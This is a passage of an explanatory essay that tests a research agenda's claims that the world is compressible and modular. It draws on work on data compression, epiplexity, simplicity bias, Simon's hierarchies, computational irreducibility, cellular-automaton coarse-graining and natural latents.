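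0.11010… becomes 0.1010…, then 0.010…, and so on.

Any error in the starting number doubles at every step, which makes the system chaotic. The law can be written in one line, but predicting the thousandth value requires about a thousand bits of the starting number. Nearly all numbers between 0 and 1 have incompressible binary digits.

How well the data compress depends on what the observer records. If she writes down 10 bits of each of the first 1,000 values, the record has 10,000 bits. But neighboring values share nine of their ten bits, so the law and the first 1,009 bits of the starting number are enough to reproduce it. If she records only whether each value is above or below one half, the record has 1,000 bits, and the same law can't be used to shorten it.

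Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that we should distinguish laws from initial conditions. The motion of three bodies under gravity is usually chaotic, so Newton's laws do not compress a long record of it into a few numbers. Chibbaro and Vulpiani give the law of refraction as a simpler example. If an experimenter shines light into glass at random angles, no law can compress the list of those angles. But the law of refraction gives the light's angle inside the glass in each case, so a complete record needs only about half as many bits.

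Wheeler uses Rule 30, the cellular automaton with an unpredictable central column, to defend the idea that the universe as a whole is compressible. Someone who sees only a few cells may find no pattern in them, even though the full history of all the cells follows from one line of code and a single starting cell. In the same way, friction and dirt might look random only because scientists see a small part of the universe. This may be true, but it is little help to anyone building a predictor, who also sees only a small part. If the outcomes of quantum measurements are truly random, as many physicists believe, even a complete description of the universe would have to list them one by one.

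### Data sets that people use

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, measured how far from random some real data sets are. They used bzip2, a common compression program, and counted the length of the program that restores the files. A large collection of Amazon reviews came to 393 megabytes, and a collection of recorded audiobooks to 8.36 gigabytes. The chance that random data of the audiobooks' size would compress as well is less than one in 10 to the power of 47 billion.

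Part of such a saving could come from a wasteful file format, so they also shuffled the data at random and compressed them again. The shuffled reviews took 837 megabytes and the shuffled audio 9.69 gigabytes. The order of the data therefore accounts for a saving of 53% in the text but only 14% in the audio. bzip2 stored most of the audio as if it were noise.

The researchers then asked how complex the labels in a data set are, given the items they label. The standard collection CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, each in one of ten categories such as "cat" or "truck". Writing out the labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per photograph, for a total of about 21 kilobytes. A neural network that assigns probabilities to the categories can shorten this list. But the description must then include the network, and an ordinary network would take up far more than 21 kilobytes.

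Goldblum and colleagues made the network small by restricting how it could learn. Training could change no more than 5,000 numbers, each of which adjusted a random combination of the network's parameters. They rounded these numbers and stored them with about 2.5 kilobytes of code. Even so, the total was well below the length of the plain list. For any set of n labels, the number of bits per label is at most

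(average bits to correct the network) + (bits to store the network and its code) / n,

apart from some small terms. The second part shrinks toward zero as the data set grows, so any network that does better than guessing will eventually compress the labels.

They also found signs that unrelated data sets share some structure. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per entry, and trained a network designed for photographs to classify the rows. The network did well, even though neighboring entries in a table aren't related the way neighboring pixels are. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple rules.

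Their tests on language models suggest that such a preference comes mostly from the data. They had versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, generate sequences of 100 bits, and measured the length of the shortest block that would produce each sequence by repetition. The average was 98.4 bits for coin tosses, 98.0 for untrained models and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. Untrained models favored repetition only slightly, and training on ordinary text made the preference much stronger.

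Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are upper limits and that nobody can prove such results for all data sets. Their sample is also biased, because people collect reviews, recordings and labeled photographs that they expect to learn something from. They don't publish benchmarks of data that look random, such as encrypted phone calls. The results refute the idea that useful data are random, but they are much weaker evidence about natural data in general.

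### Separating structure from noise

A compressed length combines the pattern with the corrections. Finzi and colleagues proposed a way to separate them for observers with limited computing power. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, take the program P* that makes the total

|P| + (average number of bits needed to describe the data using P)

as small as possible. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second term is their time-bounded entropy. For the 10,000 pendulum readings in millimeters, the epiplexity is about 1,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 30,500. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program for them just gives every bit a probability of 50%.

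Epiplexity treats the output of ciphers as noise. If secure generators exist, the output of one with a random key has nearly maximal entropy and almost no structure for any observer with a realistic amount of time. Levin's penalty on slow programs barely affects a cipher, because it lets a program contain the right key. Epiplexity depends on the average over all possible keys, so a program cannot have the right one built in. Epiplexity therefore suits the hope for readable predictors better, since people won't find the key either.

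Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's predictions improve during training. Correcting the predictions takes fewer bits per word as the network learns, and the total number of bits in excess of the final rate is a rough measure of what it learned. For example, if the corrections average half a bit per word above the final rate over a billion words, the estimate is 500 million bits of structure. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another generates, usually ranks data sets in the same order.

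In a typical data set the structure is orders of magnitude smaller than the noise. So McAllister was right that most of a raw record can be noise, though the rest may contain a great deal to learn. We can't determine how much from theory alone. Finzi and colleagues prove, on a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits the logarithm is only about 40, so the proof guarantees very little structure. Evidence that natural data contain much more has to come from measurement.

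*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to what investors can learn from markets. A risk model can learn a lot from simulated financial crises, even if the simulator is simple and deterministic, because the model receives only the prices and has to infer the pattern from them. If it receives the simulator's code, there may be almost nothing left to learn. The amount of structure therefore depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the data.

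### Why simple outputs are common

These measurements don't explain why natural data have so much structure. One proposed explanation is that simple things are more likely to arise by chance. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) illustrates this with the digits of π. Someone typing digits at random would get the first 2,400 right about once in 10²⁴⁰⁰ attempts. If a 1,000-bit program prints those digits, someone choosing bits by coin toss would produce that program about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, which is still extremely unlikely but about 10²⁰⁹⁹ times more likely than typing the digits directly.

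The coding theorem, which Levin proved in the 1970s, makes this precise. Let P(x) be the chance that a program chosen by coin tosses prints exactly x and stops. Then

−log₂ P(x) = K(x), give or take a constant.

The shortest program for x has K(x) bits and comes up with probability 2^(−K(x)), so P(x) is at least that large. P(x) also cannot be much larger, even if a huge number of long programs print x. A computer can run all programs in parallel, tally their outputs, and gradually find the common ones and give them short codes. If x were common, its code and the instructions for keeping the tally would together form a short program for x, so a common object must also be simple. Up to a constant factor, an object with a complexity 20 bits lower than another's is about a million times more likely to come up.

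In *Why the world is simple* (2019), a lecture, the physicist Ard Louis suggested that many natural processes have this bias. Nature does not run a general-purpose computer on random programs, so the theorem does not apply directly. But many processes turn a large number of possible inputs into a smaller number of outputs, as when a chain of RNA folds into a shape that depends on its sequence. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis derived a limit for such cases. If a process picks its inputs at random, the probability of an output x satisfies

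P(x) ≤ 2^(−aC(x) − b),

where C(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x from a compression method, and a and b are constants that depend on the process but not on x. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits can come up as often as once in 1,024 times, while one with a complexity of 30 bits can come up at most about once in a billion.

The reasoning resembles that of the coding theorem. If the process is easy to describe, someone can compute how often each output occurs and give the common ones short codes. A common output then has a short description, consisting of the process and the code. Dingle, Camargo and Louis tested the limit on RNA folding, systems of differential equations and a model of financial trading, and found a strong bias toward simple outputs in all of them.

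In 2022 Iain Johnston, Dingle, Camargo, Louis and others reported the same bias in protein complexes, RNA shapes and a model of how genes regulate one another, and used it to explain why so many biological structures are symmetrical. Suppose six protein pieces form a ring, and a gene needs 10 particular bits to make two pieces stick together. If the pieces are identical, one kind of joint is enough, and random mutation will produce it about once in 1,000 tries. Six different joints would take 60 particular bits, which random mutation would produce about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Natural selection can act only on the structures that mutation produces, so symmetrical ones start with a large advantage even if symmetry itself is not useful.

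The formula only limits how common complicated outputs can be, so a simple output may still be rare or impossible. It is also of little use for a process that is itself complicated, such as the panel of lamps whose tables have no pattern. If a process gives a different output for every input, all its outputs are equally likely. A cipher with a fixed key does this, because it turns each possible message into a different coded message of the same length.

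Inputs in nature also need not be random. Assuming they are is reasonable for mutations, which is why the biological evidence is the most convincing. The assumption does much less to explain the laws of physics, because nobody knows of a process that chose them. If something had chosen them by coin tosses, the coding theorem would make simple laws likely, but supposing this already assumes that the universal prior applies to the world, so it can't be evidence that the prior does.

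### How physics limits the number of parameters

The known laws of physics have several features that keep them short. In 2017 Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick used these features to explain why neural networks can learn so much with relatively few parameters.

Consider a row of 100 atoms, each of which acts as a small magnet that points up or down. A law for this system has to give its energy for every possible arrangement. Without any restriction, that takes a separate number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements. But physicists have found that fundamental interactions involve only a few things at a time, usually two and rarely more than four. If the atoms interact only in pairs, the law needs one number for the overall level, one for each atom and one for each pair. For n atoms that is

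1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

Locality and symmetry reduce the number further. Locality means that things directly affect only what is near them, and symmetry here means that the same rule applies everywhere.

| What the law assumes about the 100 atoms | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Only pairs interact | 5,051 |
| Only neighboring pairs interact | 200 |
| All atoms are alike, and so are all neighboring pairs | 3 |

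Even a law that allowed every group of up to four atoms to interact would need only about 4.1 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone.

This explains well why laws of physics are short, but it leaves open why physics has these features. Chibbaro and Vulpiani regard locality as a lucky fact. The other lucky fact they list is that events at very different scales often have little effect on one another, so an engineer can describe water by its speed, pressure and temperature without following its molecules. They also think that calling the world comprehensible because it is compressible amounts to saying that laws of nature exist.

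Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and colleagues offered a partial explanation of this second fact in 2013. They took models with many parameters and calculated how much a small change in each combination of parameters would affect the large-scale behavior. For diffusion, and for a model of magnets like the row of atoms, only a few combinations made much difference. They reported the same pattern in models from many other sciences.

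We can see why by following a particle that hops along a line at random. Under one rule, it moves one place left or right at each step, with equal probability. Under another, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two places left or right. After one step the two rules are easy to tell apart, because the first particle has always moved and the second usually hasn't. After 10,000 steps, each particle has a 69% chance of being within 100 places of where it started, and its chance of being at any particular place is almost the same under either rule.

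The two rules agree because their steps have the same mean, zero, and the same variance, 1. By the central limit theorem, almost nothing else about a rule matters after many steps. A rule that allows jumps of up to three places in either direction has seven probabilities, six of which can vary freely, but an observer who waits long enough needs to know only two combinations of them, the mean and the variance. This makes simple large-scale laws less mysterious, because a great many universes with different and perhaps complicated laws for single hops would have the same simple law of diffusion.

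The argument applies where small differences average out, but in chaotic systems they grow. Both happen in turbulent fluids. The equations for these fluids fit on one line, but Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate that describing the state of a strongly turbulent flow takes between about 10¹³ and 10²⁰ numbers. That is too many to measure, so nobody can predict such a flow in detail for long. The equations still give good short-term forecasts and long-term averages.

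Living things and computers preserve or amplify small differences in a more organized way. A one-letter change in a gene causes sickle cell disease, and one wrong bit can crash a program. A predictor of medicine or software can't ignore such details, and there is no reason in physics to expect only a few of them to matter.

### Finding a law from data alone

A short law may exist and still be hard to find. Chibbaro and Vulpiani consider a forecaster who has a long record but no theory. She looks for a past moment that closely resembles the present and predicts that what happened next will happen again. If D numbers describe the system's typical states and she wants to match each to about one part in 100, she needs around 100^D observations for the record to contain such a moment. That is a trillion observations for six numbers and 10¹⁶ for eight. They conclude that large amounts of data will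 not produce models of complex phenomena without theory.

Their estimate applies to a forecaster who assumes only that similar states have similar futures. A search for short programs assumes much more about the law. Solomonoff's error bound depends on the length of the shortest program, not on the number of variables, so a system with a hundred variables and a simple law could in principle take far less data to predict than one with eight variables and an arbitrary law. But Solomonoff's method cannot be run. Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out that usually nobody knows which variables to use, and that choosing them is the main work of building a theory. Any practical search for short programs has the same problem. Weather forecasting improved because meteorologists already had the equations of fluids and used observations to work out which scales mattered.

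### From short to readable

The physical features that make laws short do not make their consequences easy to follow. Rule 30 has all of them. Every cell obeys the same rule, which depends only on the cell and its two neighbors. If p, q and r are the states of the left neighbor, the cell and the right neighbor, the new state is

p + q + r + qr,

counting an even total as 0 and an odd one as 1. No term involves more than two cells, yet this is the rule with the unpredictable central column.

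Diffusion gives better support for readability. Someone who knows only the average and variance of a particle's hops can predict where it will be after 10,000 steps almost as well as someone who knows the probability of every hop. The details that make the full rule hard to read barely affect the prediction, so a reader can drop most of them and lose very little accuracy. Physics gives good reason to expect the same in gases, magnets and slow-moving water, but much less in cells, markets and minds, where people most want help with prediction.

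The measured data sets are more ambiguous. Much of what a program like bzip2 finds is repeated words and phrases, which a person can also see, and the symmetrical shapes of proteins are just as easy to recognize. But Finzi and colleagues relied on neural networks for their estimates because networks compress many kinds of data so well, and people can't read the structure that networks find. The description that proves the labels for the 50,000 photographs are compressible is an extreme case. It consists of a little code, some corrections and a few thousand rounded numbers, each of which adjusts a random mixture of a network's parameters. Reading those numbers would not teach a person anything about what distinguishes a cat from a truck.

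## Whether the world can be learned in small pieces

Ruthenis's plan needs the modularity claim as well as short laws. Without modularity, a reader would have to take in the whole description of the world at once. His main support for the claim comes from the way people think.

### From working memory to the world

The argument in *Research Agenda* has four steps:

1. People can hold only a few things in working memory.
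2. They still manage to predict very complex things, by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts.
3. This method could work only if the things really do divide into steps that are simple for someone who knows the earlier steps.
4. So the universe itself has this structure, and would have it whoever was looking.

Psychologists call the grouping of details into familiar units chunking, and a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon suggests that it depends heavily on the material. They showed people chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master did far better than a beginner with positions from real games, but lost nearly all of this advantage with randomly placed pieces. The master knew patterns that recur in real games, and the random boards rarely contained them. Similarly,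 if nothing in the world recurred, breaking it into parts would not help anyone predict it.

The conclusion is still much broader than the evidence. People predict some things well and others badly, so their success shows at most that the things they predict well have this structure. Ruthenis wants a world-model that also covers the things people predict badly.

### Knowledge that people cannot spell out

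People who predict well may not be doing it in simple steps. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but when they try to explain how, they mention a few features that thousands of strangers share. Similarly, chess masters can't list all the patterns they know.

Ruthenis grants that people can't fully break down most of their concepts. He says in a footnote that he would be satisfied with an external model that people understood as well as they understand their own, but he expects one that they could eventually understand completely.

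The footnote defends the plan's goal, but tacit knowledge also weakens the argument for it. Working memory limits deliberate reasoning but not face recognition, which the visual system performs with vast numbers of neurons working at once, leaving people aware only of the result. People could have a skill like this even if the rule behind it had thousands of interacting terms. So Ruthenis can infer simple steps only from what people have worked out deliberately, as in arithmetic, engineering and much of science.

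In some fields, people can predict more than they can explain. About 2,000 years before Newton's theory of gravity explained the moon's motion, Babylonian astronomers knew that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years. Their rule was easy to state, so AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, is a harder case for Ruthenis. It predicts the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, but nobody can read a theory of folding in its parameters.

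Biologists may find such a theory one day, as astronomers did for eclipses. For now, the best predictions of protein shapes don't come from a person's understanding of the parts. This matters for the plan because Ruthenis hopes his world-model will yield, for example, ways to enhance adult intelligence, which would require a lot of biology.

### Mark Steiner's puzzle

The philosopher Mark Steiner agreed that the universe suits human concepts, but thought this was itself a puzzle. In *The Applicability of Mathematics as a Philosophical Problem* (1998), he argued that physicists often discovered laws of the atomic world by following mathematical analogies, although they had no physical reason to expect the analogies to hold. In the early 1960s, for example, physicists sorted the known particles into patterns from the mathematics of symmetry. One pattern had a gap, and in 1964 experimenters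 found a particle that filled it, the omega-minus.

Mathematicians choose which structures to study partly for their beauty and convenience, which Steiner considered human standards. If the standards are human and still lead to true laws, the universe seems suited to human minds in particular. Steiner thought this was hard to reconcile with the view that people have no special place in nature.

If Steiner is right, Ruthenis's conclusion may be true, but his argument doesn't explain the most surprising part of it. The universe could divide into steps that are simple for some other mind but baffling to ours. A less mysterious explanation is that people developed their sense of mathematical beauty in this universe, partly by studying it. Physicists also tend to forget the analogies that failed, and without a count of those failures it is hard to say how well the universe suits human minds.

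### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon had earlier proposed a reason, independent of human minds, for the world to have parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever one answers, the unfinished assembly on his bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora first makes stable units of ten pieces, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten of the larger units into a watch.

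Suppose the phone rings with probability p while a watchmaker is adding a piece. To complete an assembly of n pieces, he will on average have to add a piece this many times:

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

With p = 1%, an assembly of ten pieces takes about 10.6 additions. Hora needs 111 such assemblies for each watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), for a total of about 1,170 additions. Tempus needs about 2.3 million. At one addition per second, Hora finishes a watch in 20 minutes, while Tempus needs 27 days of nonstop work.

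By this count Tempus is about 2,000 times slower than Hora. Simon's figure was 4,000, because he assumed each of Hora's attempts takes five additions. That is right for the attempts that fail, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and those take all ten additions.

Simon argued that complex things form much faster from simple ones if there are stable forms along the way, though he did not want anyone to take the number seriously. Atoms join into molecules and cells into organisms without anyone planning it. Most of the complex things we find are built in layers because layered things are the ones that had time to form.

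The same arithmetic applies to search. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. In the cipher world, as with a working safe, a partly correct guess gives no sign that it is partly correct. The modularity claim is that our world does give such signs, so we can learn it one part at a time.

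The watchmaker argument is good evidence about how complex things arise but weaker evidence about how they behave afterward. Evolution can take parts that began separately and connect them in many new ways. A watch made from stable units could in principle end up with wires running between all of them.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon therefore also needed an account of how the parts of a finished system interact. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

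His example is a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. If there are 100 rooms with ten cubicles each, an observer needs 1,000 thermometers at the start but only 100 after a few hours. The observer can then predict the slow changes that follow without knowing how the heat was first spread within any room.

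Simon thought that many systems in nature are nearly decomposable, though hardly any of the systems we can imagine are. He found this structure in molecules, whose atoms are bound to each other much more strongly than to other molecules, and in organizations, whose members deal mostly with their own departments. In an economy, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall measures. Simon made an exception for consumer spending, which is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy.

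He also noticed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. This exception is more serious than he suggested, because physical distance may not separate the parts of a brain or a modern society.

The physicist Walter Elsasser argued that in a living cell, the details of individual molecules will eventually influence what happens at every level. Simon replied that the details that control slow processes, such as growth, can be studied separately from those that control the cell's fast chemistry. This is often true, and biologists rely on it, but it doesn't help when a tiny detail affects a slow process, as when a mutation in one cell starts a cancer. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on the essay, suggests, only as an impression, that many complexity theorists would no longer accept that social processes usually come from nearly decomposable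 systems.

### What a reader of hierarchies would miss

Simon thought that near-decomposability makes it possible for people to understand complex systems. He also warned that if any important systems are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following them would take more memory and calculation than people have.

Simon's remarks about drawing suggest how this might happen. Someone who draws a face usually starts with the outline, then puts in the eyes, nose and mouth, and then adds details to each. Simon compared remembering a face this way to a topical outline, which can include how the eyes relate to the mouth and how an eye relates to its lashes, but not how an eyelash relates to a lip. People tend to lose that last kind of information, and Simon thought this was one of the main differences between an untrained person's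 drawing and an artist's.

The warning applies to Ruthenis's argument. If people notice and study mainly the systems they can break into parts, then nearly everything they understand will divide into parts, whatever the rest of the world is like. Simon left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it looks hierarchic because they miss everything else. He believed the first explanation was at least half the truth, since the watchmaker argument gives a reason to expect hierarchies that doesn't depend on observers.

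AlphaFold is some evidence that a neural network can learn patterns that don't fit into a short theory. Protein chemists had known for decades that a protein's shape depends on many weak interactions between distant parts of its chain, but AlphaFold predicted shapes much better than their theories did.

### Processes that have no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram has a more radical reason to doubt that people can understand most processes. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no way of predicting what it will do takes much less work than running it. The motion of a planet is reducible, but Wolfram thinks that Rule 30, the automaton with the unpredictable central column, is irreducible.

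Wolfram, in *What Ultimately Is There?*, bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost any system whose behavior isn't obviously simple is carrying out a computation as sophisticated as any other. A scientist's brain and computer are such systems too, so they generally can't work out what another such system will do before it does it. The principle is a conjecture, and for most automata nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

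Wolfram still expects people to find laws. He holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that people can predict with little work. The detailed motion of the molecules in a fluid may be irreducible, but the fluid as a whole obeys fairly simple laws. People perceive and study the pockets, so the laws they find depend partly on what they can compute. On this view, an observer with unlimited computing power could follow every molecule in a gas and would not see the gas become more disordered.

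Ruthenis and Wolfram can agree that people understand the world through simple laws for its larger parts. But Ruthenis infers that this structure belongs to the universe, so any good compressor could extract it. Wolfram thinks observers like us pick it out from a background that is mostly irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting it. Even if there are infinitely many pockets where shortcuts exist, they might not include the things people most want to predict.

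### Simpler laws at larger scales

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) reported a systematic search for such pockets among the 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes Rule 30. There are 2⁸ rules because each rule assigns one of two results to each of the eight possible patterns of a cell and its two neighbors.

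Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a summary, which replaces each block with a single symbol and so drops some of the detail.
3. Look for a new rule that acts on the symbols alone. Running the original rule for N steps and then summarizing must always give the same result as summarizing first and then running the new rule for one step.

The summary fails if two starting rows look the same after summarizing but lead to results that look different. The researchers then have to try another summary or block size. With two symbols, there are 65,534 summaries to try for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five, leaving out the two in each case that give every block the same symbol.

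Israeli and Goldenfeld found workable summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. Under Rule 146, one of the 240, a cell that is off turns on if exactly one of its neighbors is on, and a cell that is on stays on only if both neighbors are on. The resulting patterns look random. But if we divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether all three cells in a block are on, the summary follows a simple law. A block will be all on after three steps if and only if it and the blocks on either side are all on now.

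We can prove this by looking at how three neighboring cells could all come to be on. If the middle cell had been off in the previous step, exactly one of its neighbors must have been on. That neighbor would then have turned off, because it was next to a cell that was off, and the three cells couldn't all be on now. So the middle cell was already on, and it stayed on because both of its neighbors were on. Those neighbors stayed on because their outer neighbors were on too. A run of three can therefore come only from a run of five, a run of five only from a run of seven, and a run of seven only from a run of nine.

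The new law is exact, simple and easy to read, but it describes very little of what happens. If the row starts out random, one block in eight is all on. After three steps, only one in 512 is, and after six steps, one in 32,768. From then on, the law correctly predicts that almost every block will be "not all on", but it doesn't explain the random-looking patterns that continue in the row.

Rule 110 is an even clearer case. It can carry out any computation, so it has no general shortcut, yet one summary of it follows a completely predictable law. The pattern 01010 can appear only in the initial state, so a summary that records only whether each block has this pattern becomes all zeros after one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this trivial, but *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) presents it as an example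 of a system that becomes much simpler and predictable on a larger scale.

Other summaries are more informative. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld discuss Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each cell that is on represents a car, which moves forward if the next cell is empty and otherwise waits. If we divide the road into pairs of cells and count the cars in each pair, the counts follow a law of their own. They also match categories a driver would use: 0 is empty road, 1 is mostly freely moving traffic, and 2 is a traffic jam.

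The 16 rules for which the researchers found no summary were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these that swap left and right or on and off. Rule 30 is also Wolfram's standard example of irreducibility. The researchers suspected that their computers had been too slow to find any summaries for these rules. Others have since worked on better search methods, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), so the count of 16 applies only to the original search.

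In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that large scales will usually be simple. The complete table of what happens to large blocks is enormous, but it is highly regular because a short program can produce it by running the original rule. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules had a working summary with two symbols. When they filled in tables of the same size at random, only about one in 16 million did. Their numerical tests suggest that nearly every automaton has some working summary at a large enough scale, though for many it may be as empty as the one for Rule 110.

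These results show that an irreducible process can still be predictable in some respects. They offer Ruthenis less support, because his compressor must reproduce the data without loss. It could use the law for Rule 146 to determine which blocks are all on, but it would still have to account for the cells in all the other blocks. Many automata have several working summaries, and Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which ones are available, while the observer's interests determine which one to use.

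### Natural latents

If several summaries work, different observers may adopt different ones, and a person may be unable to understand a machine's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one observer can be sure that another's concepts contain her own. *Research Agenda* bases its account of higher-level concepts on their work.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are observations of two parts of a system. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

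The first, mediation, requires that Λ account for everything that connects the two parts. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second, redundancy, requires that either part be enough to work out Λ. For some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate it very accurately from any sizable portion of the gas, and two portions that are far enough apart share almost no other information.

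Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same system. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, then any variables Bob uses determine its value, provided that they also account for the connection between the parts. Alice's variable can be worked out from either part, so the two parts share it. Bob's variables account for everything the parts share, so they must include it. So if both Alice and Bob use natural latents, each can translate the other's exactly.

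Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use the complete record of either part as his latent variable, because once he knows that record, he learns nothing new by looking at that part again. For Alice's variable to follow from Bob's whichever record he uses, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they divide the system into the same two parts, and that the latent variables in each model explain the whole connection between the parts. All the results still hold approximately when there are small errors. If Bob's variables explain all but a few bits of the connection, and each part determines all but a few bits of Alice's variable, then Bob's variables determine all but a few bits of Alice's.

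### A coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell work out the size of the errors for a coin that may be biased. Carol starts by considering every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. If Carol knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, she could learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because both batches will almost always have the same majority. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 3 percentage points of 50%, which has a 6% chance of happening. In that case, someone who sees only the second batch can do little better than guess the first batch's majority, so they are missing up to one bit of information about it. On average, they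 should be missing about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. A more careful proof reduces this bound to 0.058 bits. So anyone whose model of the coin includes the bias can also use the concept "mostly heads" with very little error.

But the majority result isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out much of what the batches share. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have between 660 and 740, while "mostly heads" allows anything above 500. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority result accounts for less than one bit.

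The bias is a better candidate. It explains the whole connection between the batches, and an observer can estimate it from each batch to within about 3 percentage points. But no batch is enough to determine its later decimal places, so the observer has to round it, and a rounded bias no longer explains the connection completely. Natural latents outside textbook examples will nearly always be approximate in this way.

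The size of the parts also matters. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is far from a natural latent over single flips. Similarly, for 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the rest as the other.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An exact natural latent exists only if a system's two parts obey some strict constraint and are otherwise independent, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't mean that every system has an interesting natural latent. Whether most of the world comes close to meeting this condition is an empirical question.

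A natural latent may exist but be impossible to find. The key in the cipher world is an example. If we cut the stream of a billion bits in half, each half is enough to determine the 128-bit key, and anyone who knows the key learns nothing about one half from the other. The key therefore satisfies both conditions, but nobody can work it out in practice. The theorem is about what information determines, and sets no limit on the work needed to extract it. So Bob's variables might determine Alice's only through a calculation that neither of them could ever find.

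It may also be hard to understand how a natural latent produces what people observe. In the earlier example of a panel with 12 switches and 1,000 lamps, each lamp has a patternless table that determines when it is on. The setting of the switches is a natural latent, because it determines the state of every lamp and an observer could almost certainly work it out from any 50 lamps. Knowing that the switches matter is useful, but it doesn't make the tables any easier to understand. So natural latents support the modularity claim better than the readability claim.

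When parts of a system are strongly connected, their natural latents can be too detailed to summarize much. Suppose two people record the same phone call, one at each end. Both recordings contain everything they say, and this accounts for what the recordings share, so the natural latent is the entire conversation. In a society whose members exchange a lot of detail over long distances, the variables that make its parts independent could be nearly as complicated as the parts.

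Statisticians have long argued about how to interpret latent variables. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers name the factors in their models and then treat them as real things. In his view, describing verbal ability as what certain tests have in common is just shorthand for the correlations between the tests. This need not worry Ruthenis much, because a compressor is supposed to find shorthand. But a reader of the finished world-model would have to avoid the mistake Everitt describes, of assuming that a familiar name for a variable explains it.

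### Information that no single part contains

Natural latents consist of information that is present in every part. Other information, which researchers call synergistic, is present only in several parts together. For example, many stairways have two switches for one light, which is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, we have to look at both to learn anything about whether the light is on.

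The two switches and the light have no natural latent. Knowing the state of any one of the three tells you nothing about either of the others, so they have no common information for a latent variable to contain. People still understand the arrangement easily, so parts of a world could be understandable even where there are no natural latents.

Synergy is a greater obstacle to learning. Suppose there are 100 switches, and a light is on whenever an odd number of a certain ten are up. An observer who compares the light with nine or fewer switches will find no connection, so they can't make partial progress toward the right ten, and there are about 17 trillion groups of ten to try. Someone who guesses that the rule depends on whether a count is odd or even can find the ten quickly by solving a set of equations. But the world might contain synergies for which nobody has guessed the right kind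 of rule.

Ruthenis is aware of the problem. He suspects that learning an abstraction means sorting the information in every group of variables into information unique to one variable, information all of them repeat, and information they hold only jointly. He expects ordinary machine learning to be able to do this once all three kinds are correctly defined. He considers this part of the plan well developed, but the definitions are the hard part, and the guarantee Wentworth and Lorell proved covers only repeated information.

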